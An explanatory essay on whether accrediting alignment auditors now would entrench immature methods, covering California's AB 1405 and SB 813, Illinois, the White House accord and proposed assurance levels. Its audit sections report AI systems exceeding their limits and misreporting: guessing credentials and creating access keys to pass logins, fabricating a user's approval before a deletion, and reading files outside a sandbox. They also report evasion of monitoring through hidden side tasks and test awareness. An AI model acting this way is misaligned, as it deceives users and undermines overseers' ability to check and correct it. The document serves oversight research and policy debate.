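# Whether accrediting alignment auditors now would entrench immature methods

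## What an alignment audit is, and what accrediting an auditor means

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI model has goals, motives or behavioural tendencies that its developer did not intend. Most audits concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and usually take place before release. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's answers score well. Audits are needed because unwanted habits can also score well. Auditors look for lying, cheating on tasks, attempts to escape the sandbox (the closed computing environment in which a model works), and signs that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

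In most places, an alignment auditor doesn't need a credential, unlike an accountant who signs off a company's books. Researchers, companies and legislators, including California's, are now arguing over whether that should change.

The word "audit" often covers more than this. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of purpose by an organisation that tests models for deception, separates five kinds of AI audit: evaluations of the system itself, and audits of training design, deployment, security and governance. Alignment audits belong mostly to the evaluations, with some review of training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a still wider scope, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims on matters from stolen model files to users' addiction to AI.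 A scheme to accredit "AI auditors" could therefore cover many people who never search for a hidden goal.

### One audit, piece by piece

A recent example is the alignment chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. The chapter is about fifty pages long. Anthropic's staff generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for it, and experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

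The simplest component is the fixed behavioural test, a set of prompts with a scoring rule. In one test, the model grades transcripts, and the auditors check whether its marks change when they tell it that Claude wrote the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 graded slightly more leniently when told this, the first model to do so since Claude Opus 4.7. In another test, the auditors use the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) to ask the model for deliberately false statements. Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models when it judged the falsehood to be low-harm. Tests like these are easy to repeat on the next model, but they cover only the behaviours their designers thought of.

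Anthropic relies on long automated conversations, in which one AI model tests another, to cover a broad range of behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary, describes the method as the company used it earlier in 2026. People write about 1,150 scenario descriptions, and an investigator model plays them out against the target in 2,300 sessions. The investigator can set the target's system prompt, play the user, invent the results of the target's tool calls, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the target's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall on this audit than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This result only compares the model with Anthropic's other models, since no outside standard sets a passing score. Anthropic also concedes that the audit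 has limited coverage of very long tasks and of scenarios with several AI agents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the judges in an earlier assessment came largely from the same model family as the target, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

A third component is white-box analysis, in which auditors measure the numerical signals inside the network while it runs, looking for what the model's written output leaves out. Anthropic reports that these signals sometimes indicated awareness of being tested when the output didn't mention it, and sometimes indicated awareness that the model was making things up. The analysis found little sign of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Outsiders can do this analysis on a closed model only if the developer grants access to its internals.

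The review of training data produced the chapter's most concrete discovery. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is scored, some tasks opened on a login screen but the prompt supplied no password. The scoring favoured models that guessed common credentials such as "admin" or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic's staff built new environments without this fault to see whether the behaviour had spread, and found that it had. Every Claude model in production tried to get past the login in every task, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in around 20% of runs. The staff then examined every computer-use environment in the training mix and flagged about half for rewarding such hacks or leaving an opening for them. They had missed this in earlier tests, partly because they had used older, weaker models that could not find the exploits.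 This matters for accreditation because a check built around one generation of models failed on the next.

Other tests measure whether a model could misbehave undetected if it tried. In some of them, Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier released models at completing a covert side task undetected, and it controlled the text of its reasoning about as well as any of those models. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model will be harder to monitor.

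Evidence also comes from actual use, when Anthropic's staff work with a model before its release and an automated monitor reads the traffic. The monitor flagged fewer than 0.01% of the Fable 5.1 completions it read for circumventing restrictions to finish a job. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written.

An outside partner contributed the last piece, using a test that let the model send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have reached. The partner searched its records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity. It also acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught both this case and the cyber-evaluation incidents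 it had already disclosed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the alignment assessment as one of four supports for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how the company trained the models in question.

### Who does the work

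A developer's own staff do most alignment auditing. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house and had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare the draft chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate, with some omissions. Developers also occasionally examine each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic ran an automated auditing agent on OpenAI's models and reported that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned.

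The best-known evaluators outside the developers are METR and Apollo Research, both founded as non-profits. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, and its contribution to the September card dealt more with the automation of AI research than with hidden goals. Apollo first focused on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Apollo argues that outsiders have fewer conflicting incentives, since an employee may go easy on a model to avoid slowing down colleagues. Apollo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the compiler incident gives the argument some support.

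Companies also do some of the work. Gray Swan, a security firm, supplied the attacks for the September card's tests of whether hidden instructions in a web page or file can hijack the model. Brundage and colleagues include staff of UL Solutions, a long-established product-safety tester, and of the AI Underwriting Company. Governments have their own testers, most prominently the UK AI Security Institute. It tested the successor model before release, as did METR and an outside group named Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

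A credential that only outside auditors need would leave most of this work untouched.

### Four credentials

People in this debate use "accredit", "certify" and "license" loosely, and the differences matter.

Registration puts auditors on a public list and requires them to disclose information, with little or no test of their skill. Lobbyists in Washington, for example, register by filing their names and clients, without being tested on how well they lobby.

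Certification is a statement that a person, process or product meets a written standard. The organic label on a carton of milk, for example, means that an inspector has compared the farm with a rulebook. Accreditation, one level up, is formal recognition by an authoritative body that an organisation is competent to do specified audits or tests. The US Department of Agriculture accredits the firms that inspect organic farms. A licence is permission from the state to do something that is illegal without it, such as driving, and the state can withdraw it.

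Certification needs a standard to certify against, and a young field may not have one. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government body, drew on interviews with experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and testing techniques. CDEI still recommended starting the discussion early so that certification and standards could develop together. One of the standards it listed as unfinished, ISO/IEC 42001, has since been published, but it covers how an organisation manages AI and contains no procedure for detecting a hidden goal.

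Real proposals mix the four. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors that includes tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. If a law then required developers to hire only accredited auditors, the accreditation would work much like a licence.

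### A person, a firm or a method

A credential can apply to a person, a method or a firm. In a drink-driving case, for example, the police officer has passed a training course, a ministry has approved that model of breathalyser, and the laboratory that tests the driver's blood is accredited. These are separate judgements, and any one of them can be sound while another is faulty.

The same holds for alignment audits. An examiner could test today whether a person understands statistics and can read a model's transcripts carefully. An inspector could check whether a firm keeps records, protects confidential material and discloses who pays it. A firm's conduct matters because even a good method gives wrong results when the firm runs it wrongly. For example, Gray Swan found that it had run some tests for earlier system cards with the model's extended reasoning on, although the results were labelled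 as having it off, and Anthropic published the correction. Approving a method is harder, because someone has to show that it detects what it is meant to detect. That requires models whose hidden goals are already known, or later events that prove an audit right or wrong.

So the answer to the accreditation question may differ for people, firms and methods. But the three are still linked, because accreditation recognises competence at *specified* audits, and whoever writes the specification has to name some methods and leave out others. A scheme meant only for firms can therefore make certain methods standard without anyone having decided to.

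### What "preparadigmatic" means

Critics of early accreditation often describe alignment as preparadigmatic. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that a mature science works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and model solutions. Before a field has one, its practitioners disagree about what its basic objects are and what would count as proof. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when rival schools held different views of what light was and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

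Alignment researchers have applied the word to their own field for years, particularly on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many of them publish. They disagree about what it means for a neural network to have a goal, and about how well good behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research used a milder term, calling the field "still young", and warned that behavioural tests cannot guarantee safety.

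The label fits some parts of auditing better than others. Auditors now have a recognisable set of tools, and Anthropic could run its tool on a competitor's models, but auditors don't agree on how to interpret the results. The latest models make interpretation harder. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A paradigm would settle questions such as how much reassurance a clean audit of such a model should give.

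### The question and the three positions

The dispute is about whether accrediting alignment auditors now would entrench methods that are not ready. A method is entrenched when people keep using it after better methods exist because rules, training courses and contracts depend on it.

Supporters of accrediting auditors now argue that developers and governments already act on audits, so somebody should start checking the auditors immediately and improve the standards along the way. Those who would wait think official approval of unproven methods would give false assurance and make the methods harder to replace. Others would first credential auditors for their conduct and skills, and approve particular methods only after those methods have passed tests.

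## Credentials that governments and companies are already creating

As of December 2026, alignment auditors in California can work without a credential, but that may change under two laws on AI auditors that the state enacted in September. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to join a public registry. SB 813 lets auditors apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state designates as qualified to assess AI risks. Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought the deadlines forward, and a state report in November recommended licensing IVOs. Other states, the White House and the AI companies have their own schemes or plans.

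A scheme can check an auditor's identity, independence from the developer, competence and method validity (whether the methods detect what the auditor says they detect). The dispute over entrenchment is mainly about method validity, and California's two laws require no proof of it.

### The registry

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes this as registration. Because unregistered work is banned, registration has much of the legal force of a licence, though the agency tests very little before registering an auditor.

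A law firm's note on Mondaq lists what an auditor must file: its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations it holds, a description of its services, and a standard operating procedure that refers to the relevant standards. The list doesn't include an exam or evidence that the procedure works. A registered auditor also pays a yearly fee, shows its registration number in advertisements and keeps its reports for at least ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website.

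The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor can't accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign the audit to someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. Auditors also can't look for work with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban.

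This matters because people in AI policy and safety change employers often. Ziosi and twelve co-writers produced *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, for the Carnegie Endowment. Of the people who wrote or advised on it, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services. They are policy writers, not auditors, but alignment auditing draws on a similarly small group of people.

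AB 1405 also requires an audit report to state the audit's scope, its results with supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and the audit's limitations. The auditor must sign and date a statement that the audit complied with the law. For alignment work, the limitations could be the most useful part, because an auditor could disclose there that the model often identified its situation as a possible test, or that the developer refused access to the model's internals. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

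Licensed accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board can skip some of the reporting and independence rules, because the board already has its own. An accounting firm that has never tested a frontier model could therefore register fairly easily.

It isn't clear how many alignment audits the registry will cover. A covered AI audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI in order to comply with state law. If Apollo Research searches a new model for signs of deception, the work may fall outside this definition because it examines the model and not the company's controls. SB 53, a California law from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer had promised such a search in its framework, an outsider who checked whether it kept that promise would look much more like a covered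 auditor. Only audits for someone else count, so a developer's own alignment staff don't have to register.

### Designation as an IVO

SB 813 is voluntary. Auditors can work without the designation, and developers can sell AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing any audit. The designation is a form of accreditation that fits alignment auditing better than the registry does, because an IVO assesses the risks a model poses and isn't also required to carry out compliance audits.

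CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, but they don't have to show that these methods work. A firm could propose long automated conversations like the ones Anthropic uses without giving any figures on how often they uncover a hidden goal when one exists.

The agency could ask for such figures when it writes the detailed criteria. The law requires it to consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess risks and explain the basis of its assessment, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it examines. Whether to add a practical trial is probably the most important open decision in California's scheme. Such a trial could use models with planted objectives, which are hidden goals that researchers train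 into a model so that they can score auditors on finding them.

Some parts of the law favour existing practice. Where practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports that auditors prepared for substantially similar requirements. According to the note on Mondaq, this should save money for companies that have already paid for outside audits under frameworks such as ISO 42001, although the agency wouldn't automatically treat them as equivalent. ISO 42001, though, has no test for hidden goals. But the agency must also review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change. How much that helps depends on whether the agency has people who can follow the research.

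An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the IVO can't depend on the company for its operations or management. METR's recent inquiry into the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform that hosts AI models, shows how hard the rule against dependence could be to apply. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry ran on credits OpenAI paid for, and puts the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for using a model. METR could need that money even if the payment didn't depend on its findings, and the agency will have to decide whether an auditor in that position is independent enough.

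An IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report must also include any changes to its application or to the governance and funding that affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The law doesn't require an IVO to report how often its audits turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't list missing a serious problem as a ground for suspension, though the agency must consider conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's competence, which might include a serious enough miss.

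Legislators considered giving the state a larger role. The version of the bill analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission could also have run voluntary pilot programmes to test whether its standards worked. The enacted law omits the commission and the pilots, and the agency instead identifies standards that others have written. This makes the state less likely to write a bad test into its own rules, but it also leaves out the provision that came closest to testing whether an audit standard works.

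### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 doesn't require developers to undergo an audit, but it gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The company can present the audit as evidence of care, but the court can still rule against it. According to the note on Mondaq, the provision's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

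Earlier versions gave developers much more legal protection. The first would have let them use certification by a private body approved by the Attorney General as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the facts alleged are true. Legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side shows otherwise. They later removed the presumption.

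The remaining clause could matter soon. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. In a similar future case, a developer could point out that an auditor had examined the model beforehand.

The clause depends on whether an audit took place under an identified standard, whatever the audit found. A developer therefore benefits from choosing an audit that follows such a standard over a new method that may be better at finding hidden goals but isn't part of one. Those who want accreditation now and those who would wait disagree about whether the law should give audits this kind of weight.

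### The order and the deadlines

Newsom signed the two bills on 9 September. Nine days later he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order moves the agency's deadline for publishing its requirements for IVOs from 1 January 2028, set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. It also moves the deadline for opening the registry and starting to register auditors from 1 January 2029, set by AB 1405, to 1 December 2027.

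The note on Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 for the registry. December is correct, because the order's May deadline applies to Section 8898.1 of the Government Code, which concerns IVOs. The order doesn't change when unregistered work becomes illegal. If the registry opens on time, auditors will have 13 months to join before the ban starts.

The May 2027 deadline covers only the criteria and application procedures. Neither the order nor SB 813 sets a date for the first IVO designation, so the state may not have a designated IVO until some time after May 2027.

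Newsom also asked in the order for recommendations on new laws. The agency had to consider whether large developers should have IVOs permanently on their premises for periodic audits, and whether IVOs should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models. Another idea was to have outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments against standards that an IVO had judged adequate. That would leave the auditing profession to judge what counts as a good test, with no separate check on whether its judgement was correct.

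### The November report

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes a much more demanding system than the one in the September laws. The state would set baseline standards for developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and legal design, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

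The report recommends that California license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the AI companies so that the work continues. State assignment would relieve some of that pressure, but it would also make the auditors' income depend on state officials.

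Licensed IVOs would have a larger role in deciding how to test a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would then rely on an IVO's procedure to comply with the law. If better methods appeared later, the IVO would have to change a procedure that developers and regulators had already built their work around. The unredacted findings could help, because regulators could compare different auditors' results on the same model and notice when a method repeatedly missed problems.

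None of this is binding. California's legislators can introduce the necessary bills when they return on 7 December. Both of Newsom's new deadlines fall in the term of his successor, Xavier Becerra, who could keep the order or rescind it. Rescinding it would restore the later dates in the two laws. Ziosi and her co-writers argue that early choices about implementing SB 53 will shape California's handling of AI risk for years, and the same is likely true of the first IVO criteria.

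### Other states, Washington and the companies

Illinois's SB 315 instead creates demand for audits by requiring a third party to report each year, from 2028, on whether a developer is following its own safety framework. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, contrasts this with a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic has backed the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version. An auditor in Illinois could correctly report that a company ran every test it had promised, even if those tests can't find a hidden goal. The Massachusetts bill would make the quality of the tests much more important.

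Virginia considered state licences before California did. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in January, under which the state's technology agency would license IVOs with help from an AI safety advisory board. According to PolicyRisk, the law as passed instructs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The two accounts conflict, most likely because legislators removed the licence before passing the bill. Britain is also moving more slowly than California, with a roadmap that begins with auditors' conduct and skills.

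Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The external auditor provides some protection against a company simply assessing itself, but a company that broke the accord would face no legal penalty.

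The AI industry also reportedly plans a standards body that would set qualifications for auditors. It could probably move faster than a legislature and would have better access to technical staff. But if AI companies controlled it, they would decide who is qualified to audit them.

Anthropic's own published proposal, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, would legally require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review of whether the report's reasoning is sound. That review could expose a weak method, because the evaluator would be free to say that a clean result on a test doesn't support the developer's conclusion. But to judge this, the evaluator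 would need to know how reliable the test is.

### What each scheme tests

The table lists what each scheme checks about the auditor. "None reported" means no such requirement is known so far. Details of the unfinished schemes may still change.

| Scheme | Identity | Independence | Competence | Method validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registry (law; opens by December 2027) | Yes | Yes | No; auditors list the credentials they hold | No; auditors file a procedure |
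| SB 813 designation (law; criteria due May 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No proof required; applicants name their methods |
| Licensed IVOs (California report, November 2026) | Yes | Yes; loss can end the licence | Yes; loss can end the licence | Depends on standards not yet written |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | None reported | Must be a third party | None reported | None reported |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None reported | Must be external | None reported | None reported |
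| Industry standards body (planned) | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported |

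## The case for accrediting auditors now

Most supporters of immediate accreditation accept that auditing methods are immature, but they think waiting for better ones would be worse. The best-known supporters work closely together. Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, Gillian Hadfield advises the institute, and Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed auditors, helps fund it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

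### A floor under quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can lose its best goods when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one offers an average price, so the owner of a good car keeps it. The average quality of the cars still on sale then drops, and so does the price.

If buyers can't tell careful alignment auditors from careless ones, the careful ones could be driven out of the market. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $900,000 and is worth $1.2 million to the buyer, while a shallow one costs $200,000 and is worth $300,000. If half of all auditors are careful and the buyer can't tell which, the buyer will pay at most the average value, $750,000. A careful auditor would then lose at least $150,000 on every job and would have to leave the market or cut corners. Buyers would be left with shallow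 audits at $300,000 or less, even though they would have paid enough to cover the cost of careful ones. A credential that only careful auditors could get would solve this by letting buyers identify them.

The developer usually pays for an AI audit and, unlike the buyer of a used car, may know exactly how good the product is. The customers, insurers and officials who read the report can't tell how thorough the audit was. If they trust a shallow audit as much as a careful one, the developer has little reason to pay for the careful one. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem among developers, where a careless company can make much the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. They expect credible audits to expose the difference, but that only works if readers know which audits are credible.

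In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who now works at Anthropic, propose using licences to hold private regulators to a minimum standard. The regulators would compete for customers but not on quality, because to keep its licence each would have to show that it achieves the results the government requires.

There is little sign so far that good alignment auditors are leaving the market, which is small and whose buyers know METR and Apollo Research by name. The risk that they will leave will grow if demand rises faster than the supply of skilled people, and Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines. A minimum standard also depends on an accreditor who can tell good work from bad. If two diligent firms use different methods, the accreditor may not be able to tell which is more likely to find a hidden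 goal.

### Something to lose

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan describes the same soft pressure on auditors that METR's Rif Saurous described. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A credential would give auditors a reason to resist this pressure, because they could lose it by going easy on a client.

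The threat of losing accreditation is a stronger deterrent when the credential is worth more and a bad audit is more likely to come to light. Suppose an auditor expects $2 million of repeat business if it overlooks a problem, and its accreditation is worth $20 million in future work. Overlooking the problem is profitable unless the chance of losing the accreditation is above 10%.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would raise that chance by inspecting audits, and it could fine auditors for serious violations. One inspection method they suggest is re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the work with equivalent access. To keep the overseer from serving one government or the industry, they would let several governments appoint and remove board members and reserve many seats for people from outside both AI and auditing.

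Re-performance should be good at catching an auditor who skipped tests or softened a finding. It is less useful against a weak method, because a second auditor who uses the same method will probably miss the same hidden goal.

Harsh penalties could also drive away honest auditors. Most audit firms are tiny compared with the companies they examine, and a developer could sue over a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would then turn down the riskiest models, where outside scrutiny is most valuable, and want legal safe harbours for good-faith work that follows established best practices. In a young field, requiring established practices could discourage auditors from trying new methods.

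### Showing reasonable care

If someone harmed by an AI system sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, roughly the care a sensible company would have taken in its position. Courts haven't settled what that is for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that a court could decide years from now that a company was negligent to adopt an AI system today. An audit done beforehand would show that the company had followed a recognised, independent process.

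Accreditation helps because judges are not equipped to assess a technique for finding hidden goals, but they can ask whether the auditor was accredited, whether the accreditation covered this kind of audit, and what the developer did about the findings. California's SB 813 already lets audits under identified standards count as evidence. Legal predictability has been part of Fathom's pitch from early on. In *Fathom on Private AI Governance*, Freedman promised that an earlier version of its scheme would give "certainty to businesses".

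Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted third party to assess catastrophic risks, and that licensed auditors could fill the gap. Brundage thinks insurers might demand audits even if governments don't (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). An insurer could require an independent evaluation before covering a business that relies heavily on AI, or offer better terms to firms that use audited models. The AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an underwriting standard of this kind, is one of AVERI's funders.

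Brundage and colleagues are more cautious in the joint paper. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI, such as a system deleting a customer's files, better than the "fundamentally uncertain" risks of developing frontier models. The uncertain risks probably include a model that conceals a hostile goal from everyone, so the insurance argument is weaker for alignment audits than for most other audits.

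Insurance could also be used without giving auditors a new legal status. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers carry liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their risk assessments. An insurer that relied on a bad audit would then have to pay for the mistake.

A credential would give regulators a simple rule for government purchasing. A health or defence department could refuse to buy a frontier system unless an accredited firm had audited it. But the legal benefits are worth having only if audits meet a minimum standard of quality. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

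### Audits are coming anyway

Laws began to require AI audits before there was agreement on who was qualified to do them. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported that New York City and several other jurisdictions had ordered companies to commission audits, although there were only a handful of reputable firms and no established rules for their work. A new association of auditors planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certificate. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, also reported calls for accreditation and a large shortage of auditors.

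Demand for independent evaluations of AI has grown a great deal. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for them, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and about three in four Californians said in a survey this spring that the government should require testing of advanced models. The leading AI companies added their support in the White House accord, although NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that there are no uniform rules for the outside evaluators. If accreditation is delayed, developers will still hire auditors, and the public will have no easy way to tell whether those auditors are any good.

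Officials may also make up rules in a hurry. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, describes what happened in June 2026 after President Trump signed an order on cybersecurity and AI. The order set up a nominally voluntary testing programme, which Ball writes became a licensing regime for models in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

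Ball was writing about approving models, but the episode also supports the case for accrediting auditors. If officials had had a list of competent auditors and a written standard, they could have asked for something other than delay. Ball also thought that a standard published in June might be irrelevant by September, which is a reason for caution about writing one quickly.

Brundage and colleagues add that governments have often waited for a disaster before regulating. The United States made drug approval mandatory only after the medicine elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation went somewhat better. Industry leaders supported a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without one.

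Freedman and Hadfield see this summer's hacking incidents as the warning. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three companies only when it reviewed its records months later, and no independent institution would have found out if the company had kept quiet. Freedman and Hadfield say the missing piece "isn't technical talent", because METR, Apollo, security firms and the big audit firms already have much of it.

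That is the most doubtful step in their argument. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. If the science is missing, licensing auditors won't supply it. The timing argument is still hard to answer, but it supports screening out unqualified auditors much more than it supports officially approving any particular test for hidden goals.

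### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4 to show readers how far to trust it. At the low end, the auditor takes much of what the developer says on trust, while at the top it assumes the developer may be trying to deceive it. The readiness dates below are forecasts from January 2026, and the costs are loose estimates.

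| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, plus some private documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
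| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Collusion, compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, surprise inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and that even the dates in the table depend on significant investment starting soon. In their view, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work.

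The levels mainly describe how hard it would be for a developer, rather than a model, to fool the auditor. An AAL-2 auditor would use model internals to look for sandbagging, and an AAL-3 auditor would study those internals comprehensively. But Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that would remain at AAL-3. In January they thought it would be "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. A few months have now passed, and Mythos 5.1 is better than its predecessors at hiding a side task.

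Accreditation would support the higher audit levels. A single evaluation group could do an AAL-1 audit, but AAL-2 calls for an accredited organisation. Individuals would first show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialties such as alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality controls. Newcomers could still do limited technical work without a credential, and Brundage and colleagues hope to train academic researchers to increase the number of auditors. The alignment endorsement would be the hardest to design, because researchers still disagree about what a competent alignment auditor needs to know.

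### Who picks the auditor

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers who opted in would fund the system through fees, and the system would also help new firms enter the market.

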